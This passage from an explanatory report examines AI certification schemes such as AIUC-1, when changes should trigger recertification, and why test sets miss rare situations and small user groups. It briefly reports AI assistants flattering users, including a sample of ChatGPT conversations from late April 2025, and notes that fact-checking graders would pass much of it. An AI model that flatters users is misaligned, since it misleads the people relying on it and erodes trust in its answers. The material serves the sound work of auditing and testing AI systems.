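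AI services could take part in the pilot, but the scheme checks their security rather than their answers. This makes frequent testing much easier, because a script can check in seconds whether a server encrypts its data, while deciding whether an assistant has become too flattering requires judgement.

A private scheme, AIUC-1, tests AI agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a certified vendor, explains that a certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only if testing is repeated at least every three months. The tests check for leaked data, invented answers, unsafe use of tools and similar problems. An agent that changes daily would go through about 90 versions between tests, but this is still a great improvement on an annual audit of the company's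 procedures.

Zeltser raises several concerns about AIUC-1 in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The scheme does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. The vendor also chooses its auditor. Most importantly, AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Its founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This gives them a real incentive to test well, but only for harm that leads to an insurance claim, and a job applicant whom an agent unfairly ranks last may never make one. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. There seems to be no public evidence yet on whether certified agents fail less often than others.

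Neither scheme has settled which changes should end a certificate early. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI developers, proposes checking parts of a system more often the faster they change, with automated monitoring for the fastest-changing parts. After a material change, an auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. The paper acknowledges, however, that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger recertification.

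Full reassessments also take a lot of time and effort to repeat. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) describe trying to certify a small open-source system that recognises emotions in faces. They found the process well structured but cumbersome and slow, and it was harder because the system no longer had an active development team. Assessors also need new skills, and Nannini and colleagues call for competence criteria that cover statistical methods for detecting shifts in deployed systems.

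### What the tests leave out

A test set measures only what it contains, no matter how often a company runs it. If the retailer's 149 successful cases all concern refunds, they provide no evidence about how the assistant responds to a customer whose kettle has burned her. deVadoss calculates that if the test never reaches situations that make up 10% of real use, the decision whether to rely on the system can, in the worst case, be worse than the best choice by the equivalent of failures in 5% of all cases, however many cases the test includes from the other 90%.

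Small groups cause a similar problem even when the test includes them. In another of deVadoss's simulations, a system failed 15% of the time for a group that made up 1% of users and 2% of the time for everyone else. With a failure limit of 5%, it passed a test of 400 cases 85% of the time. About four of those cases would have come from the small group. To certify that group separately, the company would need a random sample of 31,200 cases from all users.

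Drawing the test from real conversations helps by including questions that nobody at the company thought to ask, but the grader still has to recognise a bad answer. A random sample of ChatGPT conversations from late April 2025 would have contained plenty of flattery, and a grader checking facts would have passed much of it. Ferrario's list of requirements has the same limitation, since a decline won't be measured if the relevant requirement isn't on the list.

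Companies could have a few people read real conversations without a score sheet and report anything that worries them. Companies could not calculate a failure rate for a certificate from these reports, but they could use them to add questions to the next test.
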